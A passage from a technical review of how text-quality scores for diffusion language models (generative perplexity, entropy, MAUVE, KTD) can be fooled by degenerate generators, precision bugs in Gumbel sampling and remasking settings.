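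Subtracting a perfect estimate of H(G) from the log of generative perplexity would only partly fix the score. It would leave KL(G|R), which hardly changes when the generator stops producing half of the scorer's texts.

### Two or three texts are enough

A more general limit applies to all scores that testers compute on one text at a time and then average. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that a generator with at most two outputs can reach every optimal trade-off between any two such scores. A trade-off is optimal if no generator can improve one score without worsening the other. For generative perplexity and unigram entropy, the proof goes as follows:

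1. Place every possible text on a plane. Its horizontal position is its average negative log-probability per token under the scorer, and its vertical position is its unigram entropy. For texts of a fixed length, the number of points is finite.
2. A generator's scores are the average of its texts' points, weighted by how often it prints each one. A generator with two outputs lies on the line between their points. All possible generators together fill the polygon that a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose.
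3. A generator strictly inside the polygon can't be optimal, because a small move towards lower perplexity and higher entropy stays inside the polygon and improves both scores.
4. Every optimal trade-off therefore lies on the boundary, which consists of straight edges. The ends of each edge are the points of actual texts.
5. Any point on an edge is a weighted average of its two ends. A generator that prints only those two texts, in the right proportions, reaches it.

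Suppose text A has a negative log-probability of 1.0 nats per token and an entropy of 4.8 nats, while text B has values of 2.0 and 5.6. A generator that prints only these two texts, A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, looks excellent on both scores. Its average entropy is 5.44 nats, the same as human passages from OpenWebText. Its average negative log-probability is 1.8 nats per token, so its perplexity is about 6, less than half the human value.

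The result also covers the common practice of setting a minimum entropy and then minimizing perplexity. A generator that produces only two texts can again reach the optimum. A more varied generator can match it only if all its texts have points on the same edge.

Replacing GPT-2 Large with a stronger model, or with a judge who rates one text at a time, doesn't help, because the points on the plane move but the proof still holds. Amin and colleagues therefore propose scores for which a judge compares several outputs from the same generator.

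Jiang and colleagues prove a related result that isn't limited to optimal trade-offs. For any generator, there is another that outputs only three or fewer of the first generator's texts and has exactly the same generative perplexity and average unigram entropy. Geometrically, any point inside a polygon also lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

In the proof, a replacement generator must preserve three quantities: the total probability, which is 1, and the two average scores. If more than three texts have positive probability, probability can always be shifted among them without changing any of the three. The shift can continue until one text's probability reaches zero. Repeating this removes texts until at most three remain.

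Amin and colleagues show that optimising any pair of per-text scores can lead to just two texts with the best attainable scores. Jiang and colleagues show that an ordinary pair of values reveals little about the generator. Their result applies even to human text, so a generator that printed only three OpenWebText passages, in the right proportions, would match the entire corpus on both scores. Its joint entropy would be at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats for a whole passage.

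With more samples, a tester can estimate the two averages more precisely, but the averages still don't show how varied the texts are. By the same reasoning, adding a third per-text score raises the limits only to three texts for optimal trade-offs and four for all others. For generative perplexity, both proofs assume that all texts have the same length, as unprompted samples from diffusion models usually do. The results show that a tester needs other evidence to rule out a model with only two or three outputs, but they don't imply that trained models really have so few.

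### Dividing perplexity by position-wise entropy

Position-wise entropy is easier to estimate than joint entropy, because the tester counts single tokens instead of whole texts. It is also zero when all samples are identical. Franca and Tong therefore examine a corrected score:

$$\frac{\text{generative perplexity}}{\exp(H_{\text{position}})} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\left[\mathrm{KL}(G|R) - \text{total correlation}\right]\right)$$

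For a generator that always produces the same text, the divisor is 1 and perplexity doesn't change. A varied generator has a large divisor, so its corrected score is much lower. The correction therefore removes the advantage of complete collapse. Corrected scores are comparable only if every generator is sampled the same number of times, because the number of samples limits the estimated entropy. With 1,024 samples, there are only 1,024 tokens at each position, so the estimate can't exceed 6.93 nats.

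The right-hand side of the equation shows that the corrected score improves as total correlation rises. This is a weakness because copying makes positions depend on each other, just as grammar does.

Franca and Tong's Mirror sampler draws the first 512 tokens of each text independently from a list of common tokens, then copies them into the second half. Compared with drawing all the tokens independently, copying halves the joint entropy but doesn't change the distribution of tokens at any position, so position-wise entropy stays the same. Copying also lowers perplexity, because the scorer can predict much of the second half from the first.

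Suppose the independent tokens have an average negative log-probability of 8 nats under the scorer and a position-wise entropy of 7 nats. Without copying, the corrected score is exp(8 − 7), or 2.7. If the second half of the text copies the first and the scorer predicts the copy almost perfectly, the average falls to about 4 nats while the entropy stays at 7. The corrected score then falls to about exp(4 − 7), or 0.05, even though the text is still a random list of words. In Franca and Tong's comparison, Mirror has a better corrected score than any trained diffusion model.

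Position-wise entropy can also miss collapse across samples. For example, a generator might always print the same passage, starting at a random token and wrapping around at the end. Every token of the passage is then equally likely at every position, so position-wise entropy equals the passage's unigram entropy, about 5.4 nats for ordinary human text. The generator has at most 1,024 outputs, all nearly the same, yet the correction divides its perplexity by more than 200.

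Franca and Tong therefore prefer to report position-wise entropy separately, alongside unigram entropy. They keep the division only for older benchmarks that require generative perplexity.

### Why MAUVE escapes the argument

The proofs about two and three texts depend on the score being an average over texts, where each text has a fixed value whatever else the generator writes. MAUVE is not such an average. In the earlier example, where human texts are half news and half recipes, a generator that writes only news scores 0.28 and, by symmetry, so does one that writes only recipes. A generator that alternates between news and recipes matches the human shares and scores 1, but it would also score 0.28 if MAUVE were an average over texts.

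The effect of one more news article on MAUVE depends on how much news the generator already writes. A generator that produces only two different texts can reach at most two clusters, so it leaves the others empty however good those texts are.

MAUVE still loses information. Clustering can hide differences between two distributions but not create them, as the identity from Pimentel and colleagues showed. The data-processing inequality, a more general theorem that Franca and Tong cite, implies the same for the encoder.

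MAUVE can fail to detect that a generator never writes a rare kind of text, even if that kind has its own clusters. If recipes made up 10% of human texts instead of half, a generator that wrote none would score about 0.92. If they made up 1%, it would score 0.999. The second loss would be too small to distinguish from noise, since two sets of human passages score about 0.96 against each other in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues also calculate that an event with a probability of 0.001 has a 60% chance of not occurring in 512 outputs, so a small sample can miss rare texts that the generator does produce.

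The number of clusters determines how much repetition MAUVE can detect. Jiang and colleagues took 64 human passages of 128 tokens, repeated each one eight times and compared the result with 512 different passages. MAUVE was 0.68 with 16 clusters, 0.20 with 32 and 0.02 with 64. When there are few clusters, 64 passages can be enough to fill them in roughly the same proportions as human text does. But using more clusters also lowered the score of human text without repetition, from 0.995 to 0.93.

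Some differences between texts are lost before MAUVE's clustering step. In Franca and Tong's set-up, the encoder reads only the first 512 tokens of each 1,024-token passage, so a generator that wrote 512 good tokens and then copied them would get the same MAUVE score as one that continued well. Generative perplexity and unigram entropy cover the whole passage, so an unusually low perplexity would be the clearest sign of the copying.

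The encoder also has to reduce each text's token vectors to one vector, and by default it keeps only the last token's. Jiang and colleagues compared this with averaging the vectors of all tokens. From a pool of human passages, they selected the quarter whose average vectors were most similar to that of one chosen passage. MAUVE for this narrow set was 0.96 with last-token vectors, close to the 0.98 for ordinary human text, but only 0.43 with average vectors. The test shows that a set of texts can lose much of its variety in one representation while its MAUVE score in another barely changes. Selecting passages by their average vectors favours averaging, so the test doesn't show that averaging is better in general.

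## Tests on text built to be bad

When researchers make text faulty on purpose, they know it should score badly, so a good score reveals a weakness in the measure. The proofs about two and three texts already establish that generative perplexity and unigram entropy have such weaknesses. Tests on deliberately faulty text also show how crude the text can be and still score well, and how MAUVE scores it.

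### Four generators without training

Franca and Tong wrote four generators that use only counts of tokens and phrases in the training corpus. None contains a neural network or uses the scorer.

- Independent tokens: the generator draws each of the 1,024 tokens separately from the 64 most common tokens, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror: as described earlier, it draws half a text at random and copies it, here using the 5,000 most common tokens.
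- Periodic-400: it lists the 400 most common tokens from most to least frequent and runs through the list repeatedly until the text is full. Nothing is random, so every text is the same.
- Phrase bank: it joins five-token phrases drawn at random from the 5,000 most common in the corpus.

Periodic-400 starts with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". The phrase bank produces scraps of news mixed with website boilerplate, such as requests for an email address.

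| Text (OpenWebText, 1,024 tokens) | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Independent tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |

The reference scores exactly 1 on MAUVE because Franca and Tong compared it with itself.

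Periodic-400 is the most damaging case. Its perplexity is close to that of human text and its entropy is higher, even though it outputs the same meaningless list every time. The perplexity is probably low because GPT-2 Large can copy from context. The first 400 tokens are hard to predict, but the other 624 repeat them in the same order. If GPT-2 Large predicted the repeats perfectly, an average loss of 7.6 nats per token on the first 400 would produce the overall perplexity of 19.6.

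A shorter cycle should therefore score even better, and it does. Franca and Tong varied the length of the list and found cycles with perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14. Their entropies lay between 5.18 and 5.64 nats, the same range as the trained models in the comparison. The result for Periodic-400 therefore did not depend on a lucky choice of length, which Franca and Tong had fixed before running the benchmark.

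The cycle also scores well on short texts. On LM1B, a 128-token passage holds a list of 64 distinct tokens exactly twice, so its entropy is ln 64, or 4.16 nats, compared with 4.33 for human text. Its perplexity is 29.4, about half the human value of 56.9 and lower than that of any trained model tested.

The other three generators are weaker attacks. Independent tokens and the phrase bank have clearly low entropy, which gives a tester some warning. Mirror's perplexity and entropy both fall within the range of the trained models. None of the four generators matches human text on both scores, so a tester who treated the human values as targets, instead of preferring low perplexity and high entropy, would have reason to inspect them all.

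MAUVE rejects all four texts, but these results don't show which fault caused the low scores. Every text is gibberish, and Periodic-400 is also identical across samples. Copying can't explain Mirror's score of 0.006, because the encoder stops at 512 tokens, before the copied half begins. That score reflects only the random words.

Self-BLEU measures the average overlap in short word sequences between pairs of samples, and is 1 when the samples are identical. It is 1.000 for Periodic-400 but 0.053 for Mirror, almost the same as the 0.050 for human text, because Mirror repeats text only within each sample.

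Franca and Tong's own measure, the Jeffreys coding divergence, uses no encoder. It fits one compressor to human text and another to generated text, then counts the extra bits per byte each needs to compress the other's text. Periodic-400 scores 3.97 and Mirror 0.479, while the worst of the trained models scores 0.456. Mirror scores close to that model because the compressor uses at most two and a half bytes of context, too little to detect that whole words are in random order.

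### Damaged human passages

Jiang and colleagues avoided gibberish by building their faulty texts from OpenWebText passages. They made five sets, each with 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens:

- Exact duplication: among passages with above-average entropy, they chose the one with the lowest perplexity and copied it 1,024 times.
- Within-text repetition: each text opens with a different human passage and starts again from the beginning about halfway through.
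- Stitching: each text joins fragments of about 256 tokens, taken from the 5% of passages that GPT-2 Large finds easiest to predict. One text jumps from Android development to professional football.
- Template collapse: all texts are versions of one article with different names and numbers. In a smaller set of 512, the versions had the same token at 986 of the 1,024 positions.
- Mixture: some texts repeat themselves and the others join fragments of randomly chosen passages.

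They scored these sets with two measures besides the usual three. One is the across-sample token divergence, which is the difference between pooled and unigram entropy introduced earlier. It equals the average KL divergence between each text's token frequencies and those of the whole set.

Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD) compares the generated and human sets without clusters. GPT-2 Large turns each text into vectors, and KTD records both how the vectors of all its tokens are distributed and where the last one lies. A function k then converts the distance between two texts into a similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and about 0.14 for a typical pair of human ones. Averaging over pairs of different items within and between the sets gives

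$$\text{KTD} = \overline{k}(\text{human, human}) + \overline{k}(\text{generated, generated}) - 2\,\overline{k}(\text{human, generated})$$

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and KTD is close to zero. If all generated texts are identical, the second average is 1 and KTD is large.

| Set | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | Token divergence (nats) | MAUVE | KTD |
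|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 14.91 | 5.436 | 2.078 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| Exact duplication | 6.43 | 5.735 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| Within-text repetition | 4.62 | 5.263 | 2.444 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Stitching | 11.42 | 5.584 | 1.927 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Template collapse | 5.54 | 5.242 | 0.209 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Mixture | 11.37 | 5.441 | 2.087 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

All five faulty sets have lower perplexity than human text. The exact duplication and stitching sets also have higher entropy, so by the usual convention they score better than human text on both measures.

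The original validation of MAUVE did not test exact duplication, since every generated text continued a different human opening. In this test, all 1,024 texts are copies of one human passage, so repetition is their only fault, and MAUVE still falls to 0.004. It falls equally far for template collapse, which a search for exact duplicates would miss because each version is slightly different.

Within-text repetition has the lowest perplexity of all. GPT-2 Large has an average loss of about 2.7 nats per token on human text. If the loss on the repeated half is close to zero, the average drops to about 1.35 nats, a perplexity of roughly 4. MAUVE is only 0.052 even though the first half of every text is ordinary, so the encoder must have processed text beyond that half, unlike the one in Franca and Tong's set-up.

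The token divergence detects the two sets that collapse across samples, but it is not a general measure of quality. It is higher for within-text repetition than for human text, because a text that uses only half a passage's words differs more from the rest of the set. A high value can therefore come from repetition as well as from variety.

The mixture passes more of these checks than any other set. Its entropy is within 0.005 nats of the human control and its token divergence within 0.01, yet MAUVE falls from 0.962 to 0.639. The smaller version, with 205 repetitive and 307 stitched texts, shows how the faults cancel:

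| Part of the set | Share | Perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive texts | 40% | 4.14 | 5.118 |
| Stitched texts | 60% | 22.16 | 5.650 |
| Whole set | 100% | 11.32 | 5.437 |
| Human text | | 15.14 | 5.443 |

The repetitive texts have too few different words, and the stitched texts have too many because each covers several subjects. Averaging entropy across all the texts hides both faults. A plot of each text's entropy would show two separate groups, where human text forms one.

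The mixture is further from human text than the stitched texts are by MAUVE (0.639 against 0.826), but closer by KTD (0.029 against 0.043). This may be partly because KTD gives little weight to a fault that affects only a small part of a set. Jiang and colleagues show that if a share ε of the texts is faulty and the rest are like human text, KTD is ε² times its value for the faulty texts alone. A fault in 40% of texts therefore gives 16% of that value, and a fault in 10% gives 1%.

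Stitching lowers MAUVE the least, to 0.826, which is still higher than the scores of most trained diffusion models in the same paper. This is plausible because each fragment is human text, and ordinary OpenWebText passages can also change subject abruptly, since researchers cut the corpus into equal lengths regardless of where web pages end.

Jiang and colleagues designed both KTD and the faulty texts, so the texts are a less neutral test of KTD than of MAUVE. Both measures also use GPT-2 Large as their encoder, so both could miss a fault that its vectors don't capture.

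### A language with known probabilities

The texts so far come from copying and splicing, not from a diffusion sampler. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, tested real samplers in an artificial language whose probabilities they knew exactly. Errors in a diffusion model's text can arise because the network predicts badly or because the sampler combines good predictions badly. Their design removes the first cause:

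1. They split OpenWebText into tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096 and counted how often each token follows each other token.
2. The counts define a Markov chain, a process in which each token depends only on the one before it. To keep the calculations manageable, Tang and colleagues kept the 206 most common successors of each token. They also added a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing the next token by its overall frequency.
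3. This chain is the language to be imitated. For any partly blank text, a standard procedure called the forward–backward algorithm gives the exact probability of every token at every blank.
4. They replaced the network's predictions with these exact probabilities in the samplers of four diffusion models: SEDD, MDLM, LLaDA and ReMDM, the remasking method of Wang and colleagues. For each setting they drew 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, using between 8 and 1,024 steps.

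In step 3, if there is a single blank between "the" and "sat", the probability of "cat" is proportional to the chance that "cat" follows "the" multiplied by the chance that "sat" follows "cat". If the product is 0.02 for "cat" and 0.005 for "dog", and no other word fits, the exact probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

Even with exact probabilities for each individual blank, a sampler that fills several blanks at once can produce mismatches like "She sell".

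Tang and colleagues measured such errors with the transition KL. For each token, the metric compares how often each successor follows it in the generated text with the chain's probabilities, then averages the divergences over the generated tokens. Texts drawn directly from the chain score 0.245 instead of zero because 512 texts are too few to estimate every probability precisely.

The table also gives the perplexity of the samples under the chain itself, which is generative perplexity with a perfect scorer. These figures are the exponentials of the per-token values that Tang and colleagues report. The last column is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct.

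| Sampler | Steps | Perplexity under the chain | Transition KL | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling from the chain | | 61.4 | 0.245 | 0.946 |
| MDLM | 8 | 192.0 | 1.071 | 0.956 |
| MDLM | 64 | 70.3 | 0.342 | 0.947 |
| MDLM | 1,024 | 61.3 | 0.247 | 0.946 |
| LLaDA | 8 | 73.8 | 1.318 | 0.635 |
| LLaDA | 64 | 18.5 | 1.241 | 0.294 |
| LLaDA | 1,024 | 13.4 | 1.332 | 0.193 |

MDLM's sampler becomes accurate only when the number of steps approaches the number of tokens. At 8 steps, 8.5% of its transitions lie outside the 206 successors, compared with 0.01% in text drawn from the chain. The overall token frequencies are almost as close to the chain's at 8 steps as at 1,024. Because the error is in how tokens are combined, scores that only count tokens are poorly suited to detecting it, but perplexity under the chain does detect it.

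LLaDA's sampler shows the opposite pattern. At each step it keeps the predictions with the highest probability and leaves the other positions blank for later steps. With more steps, the perplexity of its text falls far below that of correct samples, although its transition KL stays above 1 and the text becomes more repetitive. At 1,024 steps, one sample begins "the same time, and the same time, and the same time". No two samples are identical, so the repetition is within samples. The scorer here is the true distribution, so a stronger scorer would not have helped.

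This result doesn't imply that the published LLaDA model writes such text. Tang and colleagues argue that the sampler depends on the trained network's confidence, which reflects far more about language than which token tends to follow which. When given the exact probabilities of a simple chain, the sampler favours a few common pairs of tokens.

They also deliberately made SEDD's sampler inaccurate by lowering its temperature to 1/β, which raises the exact probabilities to the power β. As β rose above 1, the transition KL increased and three-token sequences became less varied, yet generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large improved. MAUVE, measured here against samples from the chain instead of human text, dropped sharply, correctly indicating that the samples had become worse.

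To check whether the improvement depended on diffusion, Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a plain generator that draws one token after another from the chain. With β = 1, the generator reproduces the language perfectly, and its generative perplexity is 688.4 because GPT-2 Large assigns low probability to text so unlike English. With β = 25, the perplexity is 1.27. A successor with a probability of 0.3 is then over a thousand times less likely to be drawn than one with 0.4, so the generator almost always picks the most probable successor. Entropy within each text fell steadily as β rose, so reporting it beside perplexity would have exposed this fault.

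MAUVE was less reliable when the sampler used too few steps. Across several versions of ReMDM, it stayed high and changed little between 8 and 1,024 steps, while the transition KL for the ReMDM sampler in the paper's detailed results fell from 1.083 to 0.256. A tester could therefore learn little from MAUVE about which samples followed the chain correctly. Similarly, Pimentel and colleagues found that deleting every article from human text barely changed the cluster-based divergences. The artificial language may make the problem worse, since both sets contain text that GPT-2 Large never learned to tell apart.

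The transition KL can also miss a sampler's errors. Nucleus sampling, which discards unlikely tokens, lowered it for ReMDM, even though discarding tokens that the chain does produce makes the sampler less faithful. Like the divergence in generative perplexity, the transition KL averages over what the generator produces, so omitted transitions raise it only slightly. With a limited number of samples, omitting rare transitions can even lower it by removing noise.

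### From constructed faults to trained models

One counterexample is enough to prove that a score can miss bad text. Periodic-400 shows that worthless text can have good perplexity and high entropy, and Jiang and colleagues' duplicates show that this can happen even when the text reads well.

Counterexamples don't show how often trained models fail in the same way. Jiang and colleagues searched for a passage with unusually good scores and then copied it, but training doesn't reward a model for doing this. A model that learned to print a list of common tokens would assign very little probability to human text, so its training objective would penalise it heavily. Tang and colleagues sharpened the probabilities, which is closer to practice because lowering a trained model's temperature makes the same change.

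## Perplexity gains caused by number precision and remasking

A sampler can sharpen a model's probabilities even if the temperature isn't lowered. Researchers have documented two cases in which generative perplexity improved several times over while the trained weights stayed the same, one caused by the precision of the random numbers and the other by a setting for revising text.

### An apparent lead over autoregressive models

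In 2024, masked diffusion models seemed to be overtaking autoregressive models at generating text. The paper that introduced SEDD won a best paper award at ICML. Both SEDD and MDLM reached lower generative perplexity than a comparable autoregressive model when run for enough steps.

Zheng and colleagues examined this result using public versions of all three models, which had nearly the same architecture and about 170 million parameters each. The diffusion models' perplexity fell below the autoregressive model's at about 2,000 steps, and below 15, roughly the value for human text, near 50,000 steps.

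The late gains were suspicious. More steps should help because the sampler fills fewer blanks at once, but with 10,000 steps about nine in ten tokens already have a step to themselves, so further steps should add little. Unigram entropy was also lower than the autoregressive model's at every step count, and it kept falling. The "lane" sample was repetitive, and so was another 50,000-step sample described in a summary from NVIDIA, where several of the researchers worked. In that sample, "I bet!" and "I said" keep recurring.

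Zheng and colleagues then changed the random numbers in the sampler from 32-bit to 64-bit precision. Entropy rose to about the autoregressive model's level, and perplexity rose to about 100.

### How 32-bit numbers lower the temperature

The samplers drew tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick:

1. For each possible token i, draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to g = −log(−log u), which is known as Gumbel noise.
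3. Add g to the logarithm of the token's probability.
4. Pick the token with the highest total.

Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and their random numbers are 0.4 and 0.8. The noise is then 0.09 for "cat" and 1.50 for "dog". Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.36 + 0.09 = −0.27 for "cat" and −1.20 + 1.50 = 0.30 for "dog", so the sampler picks "dog", which has the higher total. With exact arithmetic, this procedure picks each token with its assigned probability.

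An unlikely token is sampled only if its g is large, which requires a u very close to 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which limits g to about 16.6. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 36.7.

A limit of 16.6 is high enough for most purposes, but the original samplers for masked diffusion models were unusual in using a single draw per blank at each step to decide both whether to fill it and with which token. "Stay blank" was one of the possible outcomes, and usually by far the most likely. In a run of 10,000 steps, the chance of filling a given blank at the first step is 1 in 10,000. A token that the network predicts with a probability of 0.001 therefore has a probability of only 1 in 10 million in the draw. The logarithm of that is −16.1, and adding at most 16.6 gives the token a total of at most about 0.5. The total for "stay blank" exceeds even this maximum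 about 45% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the resulting probabilities. When "stay blank" dominates the draw, the formula is approximately

$$q' \approx q\,\exp\left(-\frac{2^{-24}}{q}\right)$$

where q is the token's correct probability in the draw and q′ is the probability with which the sampler actually picks it. The table applies this approximation to the first step of a run.

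| Probability predicted by the network | Share kept, 1,000 steps | Share kept, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 55% | 0.3% |

Likely tokens keep almost all of their probability and unlikely ones lose much of it, as they would at a lower temperature. The loss is larger in runs with more steps, which explains why perplexity kept falling. Within a run, the loss shrinks over time because the chance of filling each remaining blank rises.

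The limit also tends to make the sampler fill a blank sooner when the network is confident about it. Suppose the network is certain about one blank, while for another it gives 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.001 each. At the first of 10,000 steps, the sampler fills the certain blank at almost the correct rate but the uncertain one at only 55% of the correct rate. LLaDA's sampler is designed to favour confident predictions, and it produced repetitive text in Tang and colleagues' artificial language.

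### Testing the explanation

Zheng and colleagues ran a third version of the sampler to check that the limit on g was responsible, and not some other effect of lower precision. It used 64-bit numbers scaled to have the same maximum as 32-bit ones. Each version generated eight samples in 2,048 steps.

| Random numbers | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
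| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit maximum | 28.64 | 5.12 |

Eight samples give only rough averages, but the fourfold difference in perplexity is large, and restoring the limit reproduced all of it.

The evidence is weaker on whether the lower temperature or the changed order matters more. Zheng and colleagues also built a sampler that fills one randomly chosen blank at a time, and found that 32-bit numbers had little effect on it. They concluded that the order of filling was the main cause, since the new sampler chooses the order without using the network's predictions. However, the new sampler's draws have no "stay blank" outcome, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 keeps more than 99.9% of that probability. Because the new sampler removes both effects at once, the comparison can't separate them. Autoregressive models have no "stay blank" outcome either, which is why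 they can safely use 32-bit draws.

### The corrected comparison

With 64-bit sampling, all the models had an entropy between 5.60 and 5.70 nats. The diffusion models' perplexity was about 100, while the autoregressive model's was below 40. The diffusion models' apparent advantage had become a large disadvantage, which remained when Zheng and colleagues deliberately lowered the diffusion model's temperature.

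Amin and colleagues measured the effect again in 2026, using 128 samples per setting from the public MDLM model at temperature 1. They scored the samples with GPT-2 rather than GPT-2 Large, so their perplexities should not be compared with the human values given earlier.

| Steps | Perplexity, 64-bit | Entropy, 64-bit | Perplexity, 32-bit | Entropy, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 | 5.79 | 338.7 | 5.78 |
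| 64 | 154.9 | 5.71 | 107.6 | 5.62 |
| 256 | 115.5 | 5.66 | 61.5 | 5.45 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 | 5.63 | 42.5 | 5.33 |
| 2,048 | 106.5 | 5.63 | 32.3 | 5.18 |

Precision hardly affects perplexity at 16 steps, but at 1,024 steps perplexity is 60% lower with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, perplexity stops improving at around 512 steps, where it is 105.9, while with 32-bit numbers it keeps falling, from 50.0 at 512 steps to 32.3 at 2,048. Since these extra steps don't lower perplexity when sampling is accurate, the further drop comes from the numerical error in 32-bit sampling.

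Comparing entropy with the human value would not have exposed the fault at 1,024 steps. Human passages average about 5.44 nats, so the 32-bit samples, at 5.33, are closer to human text than the 64-bit samples, at 5.63. The fault is visible only when the 32-bit samples are compared with accurate samples from the same model. The original comparison was unfair because the diffusion models had in effect run at a lower temperature and the autoregressive model had not. Amin and colleagues later used language-model judges to test the separate question of whether the sharpened text was worse to read.

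### Remasking

The second case is ReMDM, a sampler that Wang and colleagues designed to correct mistakes. An ordinary masked diffusion sampler never changes a token after filling it in, so an error such as "She sell" is permanent. At each step, ReMDM turns some filled positions back into blanks, and the network later predicts them again using more of the surrounding text. The sampler fills other blanks faster to keep the total number of blanks on schedule, so it can use a trained MDLM model without further training.

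The main setting is the probability of blanking a filled token at each step. It can't exceed the share of positions that should be blank after the step, divided by the share that are filled before it, or the sampler would fall behind schedule. During the first half of a run, this limit would allow the sampler to blank every filled token at every step, so Wang and colleagues added a cap. The sampler uses the lower of the cap and the schedule's limit.

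Even a small cap leads to many revisions, because it applies at every step. On the schedule that Wang and colleagues used, the average number of times the sampler blanks each position is

$$\text{steps}\times\frac{\text{cap}}{2\,(1+\text{cap})}$$

For 1,024 steps, this gives about 4 times with a cap of 0.008, 24 times with 0.05 and 85 times with 0.2.

### Three scores for one setting

Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 samples with each of these caps, using 1,024 steps and 64-bit random numbers.

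| Cap | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 27.7 | 5.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 | 12.9 | 4.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.43 | 0.02 |
| Human text | 14.8 | 5.44 | 1.00 |

A cap of 0.2 gives the lowest perplexity, but it isn't the best setting. Its samples are easy to predict because they repeat themselves. Their entropy is 2.43 nats, which makes them only as varied as a text that uses 11 different tokens equally often, compared with about 230 for human text. Their MAUVE score is close to zero. The "love" sample came from this setting.

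The middle row, with a cap of 0.05, has the perplexity closest to the human value, at 12.9. But its entropy is half a nat below that of human text, which suggests that part of the improvement in perplexity comes from repetition within samples. Its MAUVE is also lower than with the smallest cap, so the samples as a whole have moved away from human text. A tester who only matched perplexity to the human value would choose a cap of 0.05, whereas the three scores together support a cap of 0.008. Even with that cap, a MAUVE of 0.36 is still far from human.

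Perplexity and entropy alone can't show when revision stops being useful. Wang and colleagues also ran the sampler with the smallest cap for more steps. At 2,048 steps, perplexity fell to 20.2 and entropy to 5.21, while MAUVE rose to 0.47. At 4,096 steps, perplexity and entropy fell again, to 14.4 and 5.06, but MAUVE dropped to 0.35.

The number of revisions accounts for much of this pattern. With the smallest cap, the sampler blanks each position about 8 times in 2,048 steps and 16 times in 4,096. Ordering all five runs by revisions per position gives:

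| Revisions per position | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.7 | 5.32 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 20.2 | 5.21 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 14.4 | 5.06 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 12.9 | 4.93 | 0.25 |
| 85 | 3.1 | 2.43 | 0.02 |

Perplexity and entropy keep falling as the number of revisions increases, while MAUVE peaks at about 8. Runs with more steps also fill fewer blanks at each step, so revision may not be the only cause.

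Revision doesn't reduce variety if the sampler blanks one token of a finished text at a time and redraws it from its exact probabilities, because the distribution of texts stays the same. In practice, the network's predictions are imperfect and the sampler redraws several tokens at once. Wang and colleagues also used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which discards unlikely tokens at every draw, so rare words are more likely to disappear as redraws accumulate. If each revision replaced 5% of the remaining rare words with common ones and never did the reverse, 81% of the rare words would survive 4 revisions and about 1% would survive 85. The experiment didn't test how much of the loss came from nucleus sampling.

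### Whether tuning can inflate MAUVE

Wang and colleagues conclude that MAUVE "cannot be hacked in this way" because, by definition, it measures the balance between generative perplexity and diversity. The table supports a narrower claim, that two increases in the cap greatly improved perplexity but lowered MAUVE for one model at 1,024 steps.

The reason they give is also inaccurate, because MAUVE's formula contains neither perplexity nor entropy. MAUVE compares the shares of human and generated texts in each cluster, so it penalises repetition only if the repetition moves texts into different clusters, as it evidently did in these samples. Other faults, such as the stitching in Jiang and colleagues' tests, lower MAUVE much less. The ReMDM results also don't test for collapse across samples, because the fault that entropy reveals is within each sample.

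Wang and colleagues used MAUVE to choose the cap for their main experiments and then reported MAUVE as their primary result, which is a mild form of tuning to the score. MAUVE varies between sets of samples, so picking the best of several settings tends to overstate the result slightly, even if the chosen setting is good.

### Changes in practice

According to Amin and colleagues, 64-bit sampling became the default in code for masked diffusion models after Zheng and colleagues' paper. But at 1,024 steps, Amin and colleagues' 32-bit sampler used 40% less peak memory than the 64-bit one and ran 17% faster.

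The sampler that fills one blank at a time avoids the problem without 64-bit numbers, as *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) points out, but it needs as many steps as an autoregressive model. *GRAFT* (2026) reports a direct test of PyTorch's standard 32-bit sampling function on an artificial distribution. In 400,000 draws, rare tokens appeared at 0.993 times the correct rate, with an uncertainty of 0.011. However, the most likely token had a probability of only 0.38, so the test lacked a dominant outcome like "stay blank", which would make the numerical limit matter.

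Researchers also began to report other scores alongside perplexity. Wang and colleagues reported entropy and MAUVE for every sampler in their main comparison. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) used 64-bit sampling for all masked diffusion models and raised the temperature of its own model until the entropy was comparable to that of the others.

Entropy can show that two generators differ in variety, but not which would have the lower perplexity if they were equally varied. NVIDIA's summary therefore recommends comparing models across the whole trade-off between perplexity and entropy.

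## Comparing models across a range of temperatures

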